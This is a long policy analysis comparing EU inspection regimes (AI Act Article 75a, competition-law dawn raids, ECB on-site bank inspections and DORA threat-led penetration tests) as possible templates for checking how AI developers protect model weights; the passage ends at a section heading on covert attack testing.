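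The European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) to simplify the Act, partly by centralising oversight of many AI systems in the AI Office. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from elsewhere in the Commission. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

The proposal kept the reference to general market surveillance powers and left the Commission to define the AI Office's enforcement powers and procedures later, in an implementing act. The member states moved these rules into the law itself. By 12 February 2026, the Council's second compromise text included a list of what officials may do on site, the narrow judicial review and the restriction to premises in the Union. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*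 compared the inspection powers to those in competition law. It also noted that the AI Office would no longer have to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion.

Governments disagreed about whether the new article expanded inspection powers. Austria regarded parts of it as a step backwards, because market surveillance authorities already had the power to inspect and the draft added conditions to it. It proposed deleting most of the article and citing the 2019 regulation instead. Germany asked whether all the new provisions were necessary, and whether keeping them out of the Act would be more flexible.

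The Dutch government warned that EU officials might carry out an on-site investigation on national premises if a ministry, a police force or a court used a system under the AI Office's supervision. Poland feared that access to public bodies' systems could expose the personal data of millions of people. It also pointed out that a company could escape the AI Office's supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

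The final text addresses some of these concerns. It excludes systems provided by police and border authorities, and it requires a national authority to assist whenever the AI Office needs access to a public body's data or system. The reference to providers within the same undertaking, which was already in the February draft, makes the subsidiary workaround Poland raised harder to use.

The rule against circumventing the limits on inspections first appeared in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March. It seems to address the problem that Austria had exposed from the opposite side. If the AI Office kept all its general powers alongside the new conditions, it could ignore those conditions whenever they were inconvenient.

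Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Compared with the March draft, the final version adds the power to seal premises and records and drops the plan for a general implementing act on how the AI Office exercises its powers. The Commission may now adopt further rules only on limitation periods, access to the file and the disclosure of information. Article 75a, at about four pages, is therefore likely to remain the main procedural text for inspections.

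### No stated reason for leaving models out

The legislators considered general-purpose models when they wrote these provisions. In recital 31 of the amendment, they cite the Commission's existing exclusive competence over such models under Article 88 as a reason to give the AI Office more systems to supervise. Recital 33, on inspections, mentions only systems. Neither recital explains the difference, and neither do the Commission's stated aims for the proposal. No government raised it in its comments on the inspection article.

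The most likely explanation is that nobody was trying to reform the supervision of models. The amendment dealt with the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities. That division was in dispute for AI systems, and the AI Office needed detailed rules because it was taking over work that national officials had done under national procedures. There was no such dispute over models, since the Commission was already their only supervisor and had its own powers in Articles 91 to 93. The timetable also discouraged additions, because the legislators wanted the amendment in force before August 2026 and Finland opposed any new topic that might delay it.

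Whatever the reason, the omission weakens the argument that the Commission's right of "access" to a model under Article 92 includes a right to enter buildings. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council explicitly gave the same office a power of entry in Article 75a of the same Act, with provisions for seals, police assistance and review by a judge. A provider's lawyer can now cite that article to argue that the legislators spell out a power of entry when they intend to grant one.

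## How does a competition dawn raid work?

The inspection power in Article 75a closely follows an older one in competition law. Regulation 1/2003 has governed the Commission's investigations of cartels and abuses of market dominance since May 2004. Under Article 20 (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2009), Commission officials may enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, seal rooms and question staff. The EU courts have ruled on such raids since the 1980s, under this regulation and its predecessor. Their judgments give a fair idea of what the AI Office could do during an inspection and what a court would not allow.

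A company must submit to an inspection that the Commission has ordered by formal decision under Article 20(4). If the officials carry only a written authorisation, the company may turn them away, as the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *A New Dawn for Dawn Raids?*.

### Grounds for suspicion

Before it adopts a decision ordering an inspection, the Commission must hold information that makes an infringement plausible, which the courts call "sufficiently serious indicia". A competitor's complaint or a tip from a cartel member hoping for a lower fine may be enough. The Commission does not need proof, because officials inspect to look for it. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission may inspect even if the evidence has another plausible explanation, which the company can put forward later if the Commission decides to punish it.

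The EU courts check whether the Commission had enough evidence to justify a raid. The Commission raided several tyre makers in early 2024 on suspicion of price-fixing, and Michelin challenged the decision. On 9 July 2025, the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ruled that the Commission had too little evidence to investigate the period before 16 January 2019. As European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025) reports, the Commission may not use anything it seized that relates to that period, but the rest of the raid was lawful. The fragrance maker Symrise lost a similar challenge completely, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025).

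A raid can also fail because of how the Commission gathered the evidence used to justify it. In 2017, the Commission inspected the French supermarket groups Casino and Intermarché, relying partly on interviews with their suppliers. Officials had written up the interviews but not formally recorded them. In March 2023, the Court of Justice, the higher court, held that the Commission must record such interviews even before it opens an investigation, and annulled what was left of the inspection decisions.

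Requiring suspicion before an inspection would seriously hinder checks on how a company protects its model weights. A cartel's customers, competitors or disloyal members may complain, but a developer with weak security may not have harmed anyone yet, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the weakness before a thief does. A whistleblower might alert the AI Office, but the Office could not count on that.

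### The decision and its stated subject

The decision must specify the subject and purpose of the inspection, the date it begins, the possible penalties and the company's right to go to court. The stated subject is one of the company's main protections because it limits what the officials may look for. The Commission must consult the competition authority of the country where the raid will take place before adopting the decision.

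An inspection decision cannot cover more than the Commission has reasonable grounds to suspect. In 2009, the Commission ordered a raid on the cable maker Nexans with a decision that covered electric cables in general. In 2012, the General Court found that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement only for high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and annulled the decision for all other cables.

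Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, won a case in 2015 about what officials may look for during a raid. The Commission had raided it in 2011 over the price of electricity for trains. Before the raid, the Commission also told its officials about a separate complaint, which concerned a subsidiary that runs freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order two more inspections. The Court of Justice annulled both orders. It held that the officials should have been told only about the subject of the first raid, because knowing about the other complaint made them likely to search for evidence the first decision did not cover.

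Officials may still take note of what they find by chance. Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 restricts the use of information to "the purpose for which it was acquired", but in *Dow Benelux* (1989) the Court of Justice held that the Commission may open a new investigation to verify or supplement information it happened to find. The access list in the earlier Dublin example would probably count as a chance find, since the company produced it in answer to a question about image marking. It would not count if someone in Brussels had told the officials to look for documents about the weights.

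### Arrival and search

The European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* sets out what happens on the day of a raid. The Commission last revised the note in March 2024, and that version was still on its *Inspections* page in August 2026.

The officials arrive without warning, show proof of identity and hand over a certified copy of the decision. They do not have to justify the decision or elaborate on its subject. The company may call its outside lawyers, but the officials can enter and occupy offices of their choice without waiting for them. They accept only a short delay before examining records.

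Most of the search now takes place on computers. Under the note, officials may search servers, laptops, phones, backup tapes and cloud services, as well as private devices that employees use for work and have on the premises. They can use the company's own search functions or bring forensic software, which makes an exact copy of a drive and can recover deleted files. Company representatives may watch but not interfere.

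The officials can also require the company's technicians to run commands, block user accounts, disconnect computers from the network, remove drives and provide support with administrator access. If asked, the company must supply log files showing how the technicians carried out these instructions.

These powers would help officials test the claim that only twelve people can export a model's weights. They could have an administrator list every account with export rights, then copy the list before anyone could prepare a more favourable one. They could also block the account of an employee who seemed likely to delete evidence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, by contrast, the company prepares its reply over days or weeks and sends only the finished document.

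Officials reach cloud accounts through the company's terminals on site, so the search has to start from somewhere inside the EU. McCann FitzGerald notes that inspectors cannot capture data that is inaccessible from the premises. In a case brought by the security-equipment maker Nuctech, the General Court rejected the argument that the Commission cannot require access to data stored outside the EU.

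### Questions to staff

The power to question staff matches the one in Article 75a. If officials question someone whom the company has not authorised to speak for it, the Commission gives the company a deadline to correct or add to the answers, but the original answers stay on file. Investigators would still have an engineer's unprepared remark that "everyone on the storage team uses the same password", even if the company's lawyers later sent a more careful account.

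The company must answer factual questions, but since *Orkem* (1989) the Commission may not force it to admit an infringement. The officials also may not read confidential advice from independent lawyers about the company's defence. This protection covers only advice from lawyers entitled to practise in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and the Court of Justice refused in 2010 to extend it to in-house lawyers. The Commission could therefore read advice that an American developer had taken on its security from its own legal department, or from a San Francisco firm whose lawyers were qualified only in the United States.

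### Seals and the second half of the search in Brussels

As under Article 75a, officials can seal rooms and records overnight, and the company must keep the seals intact until the officials return. The search is often unfinished when they finally leave the premises. They may then take a copy of the remaining data to Brussels in a sealed envelope and continue there. The company can send representatives to watch them open the envelope and to attend the rest of the search.

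The raid on Red Bull shows how large this second stage can become. In March 2023, after a complaint from a competitor, the Commission inspected the company's offices in Austria, France and the Netherlands. It took five terabytes of data and then asked for another 16.6, according to LexBlog, and it expected the analysis to last at least six months. FoodBev reports that officials continued the search in Brussels in June and again in August and September. Red Bull asked the General Court to suspend this stage, but the court's president refused.

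On 15 October 2025, in *Red Bull and Others v Commission* (2025), the General Court dismissed Red Bull's challenge to the inspection decision. It had contested the Commission's reasons, the strength of its evidence and the proportionality of the raid. Luther's *Durchsuchungen bei Red Bull* (2025) notes that the court would not review the officials' conduct in the same case, because an action against an inspection decision covers only the decision. A company that objects to their conduct generally has to wait until the Commission takes a further step that can be challenged, such as a fine.

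Under a 2020 judgment, again involving Nexans, the Commission may have to reimburse costs that arise solely because the search continues in Brussels. It agreed to pay Red Bull's travel costs of this kind but not the fees of two law firms, arguing that the company would have needed its lawyers anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union has announced that the General Court ruled for the Commission on the fees too.

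The copies would themselves be a security concern for an AI developer, because a complete set of access lists, network diagrams and reports on known weaknesses would help anyone planning to steal the weights. The Commission encrypts the files it selects for the case and wipes its forensic equipment at the end of an inspection. A developer might still reasonably ask to keep the most sensitive records on its premises. The note describes a procedure that would allow this, in which the Commission can leave the sealed envelope with the company and return for it on an announced visit.

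### Homes and the national judge

Under Article 21, the Commission can also search other premises, including the homes of directors and employees, if it reasonably suspects that they contain business records that may help prove a serious infringement. It must always get permission from a national judge first. Its officials may examine and copy records, but they cannot seal anything or demand explanations.

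The Commission needs a judge's permission to inspect business premises only if the company resists and national law requires that permission before the police or another authority can help. This arrangement goes back to 1987, when the German chemical company Hoechst turned officials away. In 1989, the Court of Justice ruled that the right to the inviolability of the home did not cover business premises. But it also held that companies are protected against arbitrary or disproportionate searches, and that the Commission must follow national procedures if it needs force to get in.

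In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the court clarified that the judge may review the proportionality of the search but not the need for it. Article 20(8) of Regulation 1/2003 turned this test into legislation, and Article 75a of the AI Act repeats it. The court also followed a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in accepting that the protection of the home could extend to business premises in some circumstances.

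In *Deutsche Bahn*, the company also argued that the Commission should have obtained a warrant before the first raid. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the EU courts can review an inspection decision afterwards and stop the Commission from using what it found. Later review may be adequate in a cartel case, but it would be less reassuring to an AI developer worried about leaks, because officials would still know how the model's weights are stored even if a court ruled against the inspection.

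### What surprise adds to a written request

The fines in the table show how companies and their employees sometimes obstruct inspections. One fine was instead for an incomplete answer to a written request.

| Company | Conduct | Year of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON Energie | Broken seal on a room of documents | 2008 | €38 million |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux | Broken seal on an office | 2011 | €8 million |
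| Energetický a průmyslový holding | Failure to keep an email account blocked, and diversion of incoming emails | 2012 | €2.5 million |
| International Flavors & Fragrances | Deletion of WhatsApp messages | 2024 | €15.9 million |
| Eurofield and Unanime Sport | Incomplete answer to a written request | 2025 | €172,000 |

Officials inspecting E.ON in Munich in 2006 locked the documents they had collected in a room and sealed the door for the night. In the morning, the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. E.ON suggested harmless causes, including a cleaning product and vibrations, but the courts were not persuaded, and the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's fine in 2012. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or touched the documents. Otherwise, a company could break a seal and rely on the Commission's inability to tell what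 was missing.

The American company International Flavors & Fragrances was a target of the same investigation as Symrise. After learning of the raid in March 2023, one of its senior employees deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission discovered the deletion and later halved the resulting fine because the company cooperated. If the Commission had sent a letter asking for relevant messages instead, the employee could have deleted them without hurrying, and the company might have replied in good faith that it had none.

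People can still destroy evidence during a surprise inspection, but they have only minutes or hours to do it, and forensic specialists are already in the building. The company must also take particular care to preserve evidence once officials notify it of the inspection decision, and it can be fined if anyone deletes a file after that.

The Commission can also penalise companies for incomplete replies to written requests. Hengeler Mueller's *Dawn Raids and Paper Trails* cites the fine on Eurofield and Unanime as a warning that companies can still get into trouble long after the officials have left. But the Commission has to know, or at least suspect, that something is missing before it can punish an incomplete reply, and a raid is one of the better ways to find out.

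The maximum fine for obstruction is 1% of worldwide annual turnover, compared with 10% for a cartel. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks up to €200 million for destroying evidence and up to €2 billion for the cartel that the evidence might prove. Obstruction can also increase the eventual cartel fine, but this is a weak deterrent if the destroyed evidence was the only proof of the cartel. A company that keeps the officials out faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

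### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The regulation was written when officials expected to find records on paper. In July 2025, the European Commission asked for views on three new powers in *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025). The first would let the Commission order a company to preserve information without visiting it. The second would let officials inspect all business records remotely, without entering the premises, "regardless of the storage location of the data". The third would let officials summon people for questioning. At present, they need a person's consent to question them, except during an inspection.

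National competition authorities broadly supported all three, according to the European Commission's November 2025 presentation *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*. Other respondents generally wanted any new powers to come with safeguards. McCann FitzGerald reports that some considered preservation orders less intrusive than raids, while others questioned why the Commission needed them when companies must already preserve evidence. On remote inspections, respondents asked for a formal decision, a clearly defined scope and the right to have a lawyer present, as in an ordinary raid.

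The Commission planned to propose the reform in the third quarter of 2026, with adoption by the Council in 2027 or 2028. Until a reform takes effect, officials have to enter a building before they can search a company's cloud accounts.

The remote option matters for AI because it would let officials choose which records to examine, the most useful part of a dawn raid, even if the company had no office with servers in the EU. They still could not inspect the servers themselves. The reform covers only competition cases, so the AI Office would need its own legislation to examine records remotely.

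### The same powers over platforms

The Commission has similar powers under two newer laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) aims to keep digital markets open to competitors by regulating "gatekeepers", large companies that control important digital services such as app stores and search engines. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content.

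Article 23 of the DMA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*, gives the Commission the same powers to enter, examine and copy as Regulation 1/2003. It also lets the Commission require access to, and explanations of, the company's organisation, IT systems, algorithms and handling of data. Article 69 of the DSA has a comparable list, and also lets the Commission bring outside auditors and experts and inspect the premises of other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. Both laws thus allow officials to ask the people who run a system, on site, how it works, which is closer to what a security inspector would want than a search for incriminating emails.

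Several model developers are already subject to these laws because of their other products. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are gatekeepers under the DMA, for services such as Google's search engine and Amazon's marketplace. In June 2026, the Commission took the view that it should also designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, as EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026) reports. The Commission is also applying competition law to AI products. It has ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while it investigates whether Meta broke the rules.

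If the Commission designated a chatbot or an AI search service under the DMA or the DSA, its provider would be subject to inspections too. Under the DSA, officials could visit to find out how the service ranks its sources or what it does about illegal content. The visit would have to concern the duties in that law, and neither law contains a general duty to protect model weights from theft. If officials found evidence of poor security on a DSA visit, the 2026 amendment would also require them to get the company's agreement before using it to enforce the AI Act.

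The Commission may therefore enter Google's offices to investigate a cartel, the treatment of rival services in search results, or the spread of illegal content on YouTube. But it has no express power to enter the same offices to check who can copy the weights of Gemini, Google's most capable model.

### Looking for evidence is not testing a defence

A dawn raid would still be an imperfect template for security inspections, because its purpose is to establish what people did. A single email may prove that two companies agreed on prices in 2022, but whether a model's weights are safe depends on what a capable attacker could do in the future. Company records can show that the weights are unsafe, for example if they include an export that nobody approved or an engineer's warning about an unpatched server, but they cannot rule out weaknesses that the company has not discovered.

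The powers in Article 20 reflect that purpose. Officials may examine records, copy them and ask for explanations, and the commands they have technicians run are meant to gather information. The article does not allow them to attack the company's network or send its staff forged emails to see who opens them. A team could therefore leave with every access log from the past year and still not know whether a skilled intruder could get past the company's security.

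## What do ECB inspectors do inside a bank?

An ECB inspection is more like a security check than a dawn raid is, because the inspectors assess how well a bank controls its risks and need not suspect it of breaking the law. The ECB has directly supervised the larger banks in the euro area since November 2014. A bank usually qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets or is one of the three largest in its country. A permanent team of ECB and national supervisors monitors each of these banks all year, relying mainly on information the bank reports. Inspectors visit partly to check that this information is accurate.

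### The legal powers

Articles 10 to 13 of *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) set out the ECB's investigatory powers. Article 10 lets the ECB demand information from banks, their holding companies and the firms to which they outsource work. Under Article 11, it may examine and copy their records and require explanations from their staff. Article 12 lets it enter business premises, and Article 13 covers court permission to do so.

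The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) says that the right of entry extends to a bank's outside suppliers. If a bank keeps its customer data with a cloud company, for example, inspectors can visit that company too. Article 75a of the AI Act might not cover an AI provider's outside suppliers.

Every inspection requires a formal ECB decision that states its subject and purpose. The ECB does not need the "sufficiently serious indicia" that the Commission needs for a dawn raid, so it could inspect a bank's computer security simply because nobody had examined it for several years.

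The ECB must notify the bank at least five working days before the inspection starts, and usually does so a few weeks ahead. It may arrive without notice if the "proper conduct and efficiency of the inspection" require it. Under the guide, the ECB makes unannounced visits when an event at a bank calls for immediate action. It must still inform the national supervisor first.

The ECB needs a court's permission only where national law requires it. As in competition law, that court may not decide whether the inspection is necessary. If someone at the bank resists, the national supervisor must help the inspectors. Outside the EU, the inspectors also need the consent of the local authorities.

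### From the annual plan to the opening meeting

The ECB plans its inspections at least once a year and gives each bank a simplified list of the coming year's supervisory work. A bank may therefore know about an inspection months before the formal notice arrives.

The ECB appoints a head of mission, who runs the inspection and is the only person who signs the report. Members of the bank's regular supervisory team may join the inspection but not lead it, which helps if the inspectors find something that the regular team missed. National authorities supply most of the inspectors (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026, *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations*). Outside consultants can take part if they sign confidentiality agreements.

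Before arriving, the head of mission asks for documents such as an organisation chart and the bank's written procedures. The bank also has to provide a lockable room close to the department under inspection. At the opening meeting, the head of mission explains the scope of the work to the board member responsible for the subject or, if there is none, to a senior manager.

Advance notice gives the bank time to tidy up. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis) reports that some banks start correcting weaknesses immediately after the opening meeting. A cartel investigator would regard that as lost evidence, but for a bank supervisor it is partly a success, provided the bank doesn't return to its old habits once the inspectors leave.

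### Weeks of fieldwork

Inspectors typically spend four to 16 weeks on the investigation itself. The guide describes several techniques they can use. Suppose, for example, that a bank claims only 12 people can export its complete customer database.

Inspectors interview bank staff. For example, they ask database administrators how someone gets access to a database and compare the answers with the written policy. At least two inspectors attend any significant interview. The bank may appoint a contact person to arrange meetings, but inspectors can speak to other employees directly, without the contact person present.

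In a **walk-through**, the team follows a process from beginning to end to see whether the bank applies it as described. For example, inspectors might trace one employee's request for export rights from the application form, through the manager's approval, to the change in the database. If the administrator can grant the rights without waiting for the approval, the bank has a written control that it does not enforce.

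Inspectors cannot check every user account, so they might take a sample of 40 employees who recently left or changed jobs and see whether they still have their old access. If five did, that would suggest the bank has a general problem with removing old permissions. If inspectors extrapolate from a sample to the whole bank, they must show the bank their method.

The bank must give inspectors read-only access to all relevant IT systems. They can search the live database for every account with export rights, so they don't have to rely on a list prepared by the bank.

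These techniques would work much the same way for checking a claim about who can export model weights. A walk-through would be especially useful, because documents could show the AI Office that a provider has an approval process but not whether its engineers bypass it.

The inspectors may not request or accept permission to change data, and they must follow the bank's rules on data protection and physical access as far as their work allows. These limits should reassure a company that worries about leaks or accidental damage. They also mean that inspectors do not try to break into the bank's systems, which is the purpose of the separate attack tests under DORA.

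### The report and the repairs

The inspectors grade each finding by its actual or potential impact on the bank, from F1 (low) to F4 (very high). ECB staff and the national authority check the draft report for consistency before the bank sees it. The head of mission then presents the findings at an exit meeting, after which the bank has two weeks to comment in writing. The final report includes the bank's comments and the head of mission's replies.

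Mercier and colleagues report that the average time from the opening meeting to the final report was 29 weeks in 2026, down from 33 the year before. That is a long time to leave a serious security hole open, but the bank can start repairs before the report arrives because inspectors can discuss preliminary findings with it during the fieldwork.

An inspection usually ends with a letter of recommendations, which are not legally binding. The ECB can instead issue a binding decision, and has done so for severe weaknesses found on site (ECB, 2025). After a binding decision, the bank must submit an action plan, and its regular supervisors monitor the repairs until they are complete. If the bank misses a deadline, the ECB can enforce the measures, in some cases with penalties that grow daily.

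The ECB is revising its guide and intends to make inspections shorter and more targeted. In June 2026, it said it expected to publish the new version by the end of the year.

### IT and cyber inspections

In 2025, the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections and 77 investigations of the internal models that banks use to calculate their capital requirements, according to its annual report (ECB, 2026). Together they led to almost 63% of that year's new supervisory measures. Twenty-two of the inspections, each at a different bank, concerned IT risk, up from 19 in 2024. Another eight covered operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep its services running during a disruption. The ECB's stress test that year covered 96 banks. Inspecting the IT of all of them would take more than four years at 22 a year.

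Most of the IT inspections examined cybersecurity and how banks manage the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers. The regular supervisory teams requested other IT inspections because of concerns about particular banks.

The largest share of severe IT findings concerned IT and cybersecurity management, particularly how banks protect data and detect attacks. Inspectors also found considerable deficiencies in outsourcing, as they had the year before. They found other significant weaknesses in how banks identify and assess IT risks and in how well boards oversee those risks. The ECB describes these findings only in general terms and does not name the banks.

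The two most prominent weaknesses would also matter at an AI developer, where poor data protection could let a thief reach the model weights and poor detection could let the theft go unnoticed. In 2025, ECB inspectors were still finding severe weaknesses at banks that had been under supervision for years. That is a reason not to take an AI developer's account of its own defences on trust, even though AI developers may well have better security engineers than many banks.

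In 2026, the ECB wrote to banks about cyber-attacks that use AI. It called on them to resolve open findings on IT and security without delay, including those from on-site inspections (A&amp;O Shearman, *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

### Do inspectors find what reports leave out?

The best evidence on what inspections change comes from small Italian banks. These banks report their balance sheets and lending to the Bank of Italy every month, and it also inspects some of them without warning. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) measures the effects of these inspections, based on how the Bank of Italy chose which banks to inspect between 2010 and 2017.

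Each year, the Bank of Italy excluded banks that passed its standard checks, leaving about 143 mutual banks (local cooperative lenders) eligible for inspection. A computer program ranked these banks using factors such as region, organisational structure and time since the last visit, and the number of available inspectors determined how many of them were visited. On average, inspectors visited 77 and did not visit the other 66. Passalacqua and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups before the inspections, so they treated the selection as nearly random and compared how the groups changed over time.

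Within a quarter of an inspection, banks increased the stock of loans they classified as non-performing by about 3.6% relative to eligible banks that inspectors had not visited. Over the same period, they increased their provisions, the money set aside for losses, by about 3.8%. On site, inspectors could read loan applications, documents about collateral, and emails between the bank and the borrower, which the monthly reports did not contain. Passalacqua and colleagues conclude that banks tend to under-report bad loans when nobody checks their reporting.

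Passalacqua and colleagues did not have the exact details of the selection rule, which is confidential. The Bank of Italy also picked about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a whistleblower's tip. Inspectors can force a bank to reclassify a loan, so part of the increase may reflect their stricter judgement rather than concealment by the bank. The results come from small local lenders that had no warning, whereas the ECB usually announces its inspections of large banks.

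Jo and colleagues studied 81 large banks under ECB supervision that had substantial commercial property loans, using data from 2020 to 2024. The ECB had inspected these loans on site at 22 of the banks and reviewed them remotely at another 15. After an on-site inspection, a bank's coverage ratio (its provisions as a share of its non-performing loans) rose by about 12 to 14 percentage points relative to banks that had neither kind of check, and the increase lasted at least two years. The remote reviews had a much smaller effect, which faded after two quarters.

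The inspectors' presence alone may not explain the difference. The inspections led to 297 supervisory measures, about 13 per bank, while the desk reviews led to 76, or about five per bank. The inspected banks may have improved because they had more measures to carry out. The ECB also chose which banks to inspect based on risk, and Jo and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause and effect.

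Supervisors can also uncover misreporting remotely if they have good enough data. Brazil's central bank uses software to help supervise banks. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that when this software led to supervisory action, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. But the AI Office receives no regular, standardised data on who can access model weights, so such software would have little to analyse.

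These results all concern loans. The closest evidence on cybersecurity comes from the ECB's 2024 exercise on how banks would recover from a cyber-attack. According to *Disciplining digital risk*, banks that lagged behind in cybersecurity increased their cybersecurity investment by about 80% relative to their peers after the ECB announced the exercise. The response was stronger at banks under more intensive supervision. Scrutiny apparently made these banks spend more, but higher spending does not necessarily make a system harder to break into.

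### Why banks let the inspectors in

A bank cannot operate without a licence, which the ECB can withdraw under Article 14 of Regulation 1024/2013. The ECB also has less extreme ways to put pressure on a bank. It uses inspection findings in its regular review of each bank, which determines how much capital the bank must hold above the general minimum, so weak controls can cost a bank money even without a fine. A bank that obstructs an inspection also has to deal with the same supervisors the following month, when it may need their approval for a new director.

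Inspections are routine, so a visit does not mean that the bank has done anything wrong. Managers know roughly what the inspectors will ask for, and many have been through an inspection before.

A model provider needs no EU licence. It must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk but can sell the model without waiting for approval. The Commission can fine the provider or request the model's withdrawal. The ECB can also respond to a moderate weakness by raising a bank's capital requirement, which makes the weakness more expensive for the bank, but the Commission has no equivalent power over model providers. The AI Act also does not provide for an annual programme of visits, so a provider would probably see a first inspection as an accusation.

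The EU could introduce inspections of AI providers even though they need no licence. Competition officials already enter the premises of unlicensed companies, and Article 75a allows the AI Office to inspect the makers of some AI systems without first suspecting a breach. Licensing helps more after an inspection, because a bank that could lose its licence has strong reasons to cooperate and fix what the inspectors find.

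Regular inspections would also require many more people. The Bank of Italy sent five inspectors on average to each small mutual bank, while the AI Office had 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026. If 15 companies provided models with systemic risk, the unit would have between two and three people per company, even if they did no other work. The ECB can draw on national authorities for most of its inspectors, but the Commission is the only supervisor of general-purpose models.

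## How does DORA test a financial firm against a realistic attacker?

Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) require the EU's most important financial firms to commission attacks on their own working computer systems and keep the plan secret from the staff who defend them. DORA calls this a threat-led penetration test because the testers imitate attackers who might plausibly target the firm. ECB inspectors, by contrast, can search a bank's live access lists but do not try to break in.

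DORA also requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, for example with vulnerability scans or reviews of physical security. A threat-led test follows an attack across the whole firm, including its employees and procedures, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines a single system.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They mirror TIBER-EU, a testing framework for "threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming". The Dutch central bank (DNB) has run tests of this kind since 2016 and describes them as the foundation of DORA's tests (DNB, 2025). Firms can use the current version of the framework, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), as a handbook for meeting DORA's requirements.

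### Which firms must test

By default, the testing obligation covers systemically important banks, the central counterparties that guarantee trades, and the central depositories that record who owns securities. It also covers the biggest trading venues and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority in charge can excuse a firm whose importance and risks do not justify a test. It can also add other kinds of firm, such as crypto-asset companies.

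A firm must test at least every three years, although the authority can ask for more or fewer tests depending on the firm's risks. The ECB is the authority for the large banks it supervises, and in November 2025 it issued a guide on how it applies TIBER-EU to them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). National arrangements vary. In Finland, for example, the Bank of Finland provides the officials who oversee tests under an agreement with the country's financial supervisor, as Buuri explains in *DORA and threat lead penetration testing* (2026). Firms that DORA does not require to test can volunteer, and DNB offers them a test with the same content.

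### Who attacks, who manages and who oversees

The firm manages the test, pays for it and remains responsible for the consequences. It appoints a small control team of employees who are senior enough to stop the exercise. This team hires the testers and an outside company that researches likely attackers. Within the firm, only the control team and the board should know about the test. The defenders may include a supplier's security staff as well as the firm's own.

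The authority assigns a test manager and at least one deputy. The firm needs the authority's approval for the scope, the research on attackers and the attack plan, and the authority can stop it from hiring unsuitable testers. During the attack, the testers report to the test manager at least once a week. This is supervised testing rather than an inspection, because the officials do not carry out the attack or search the firm's offices.

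A firm that chooses and pays its own testers may be tempted to pick lenient ones, so the European Commission requires an outside team to have a leader with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references from earlier work. A firm can depart from these requirements only in exceptional circumstances, and must then manage the extra risk. Large banks supervised by the ECB must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must use outside testers for every third test. The test manager can declare a test invalid if anyone cheats or compromises its secrecy.

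The Commission encourages authorities to keep test managers from supervising the same firm during a test. In Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Rob Wassink DNB on cyber testing*, an interview published by the Dutch insurers' association, Wassink says that the central bank's nine-person test team is separate from its supervisors and does not give them the results. This is meant to make firms more willing to share information. The firm itself reports to its supervisor, and DORA requires it to hand over a summary of the findings and its plan for fixing the weaknesses.

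### Choosing the targets and the attackers

If the ECB notifies a large bank that it must run a test, the bank has three months to submit a project plan, name the head of its control team and choose a code name, which everyone then uses instead of the bank's name. Within six months of the notification, the bank must submit a scope document that its board has approved.

The scope document lists all the bank's critical functions, such as processing payments, and the computer systems that support them. If the bank leaves a function out of the test, it must explain why. For each system in scope, the bank also sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. For the payment system, the flag might be the ability to approve a transfer. Testers can use the bank's entire network as a route to the flag, so the bank cannot protect itself by declaring a poorly defended office computer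 out of scope.

The intelligence company then spends about four to six weeks studying who might attack the bank and what an outsider could learn about it. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and, where relevant, ways into the bank's buildings. It proposes several attack scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One may involve a threat not yet seen in practice.

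The testers usually need another two or three weeks to turn the scenarios into a detailed plan. The plan must state which methods are off limits and how the testers will avoid causing damage.

### At least 12 weeks of covert attack

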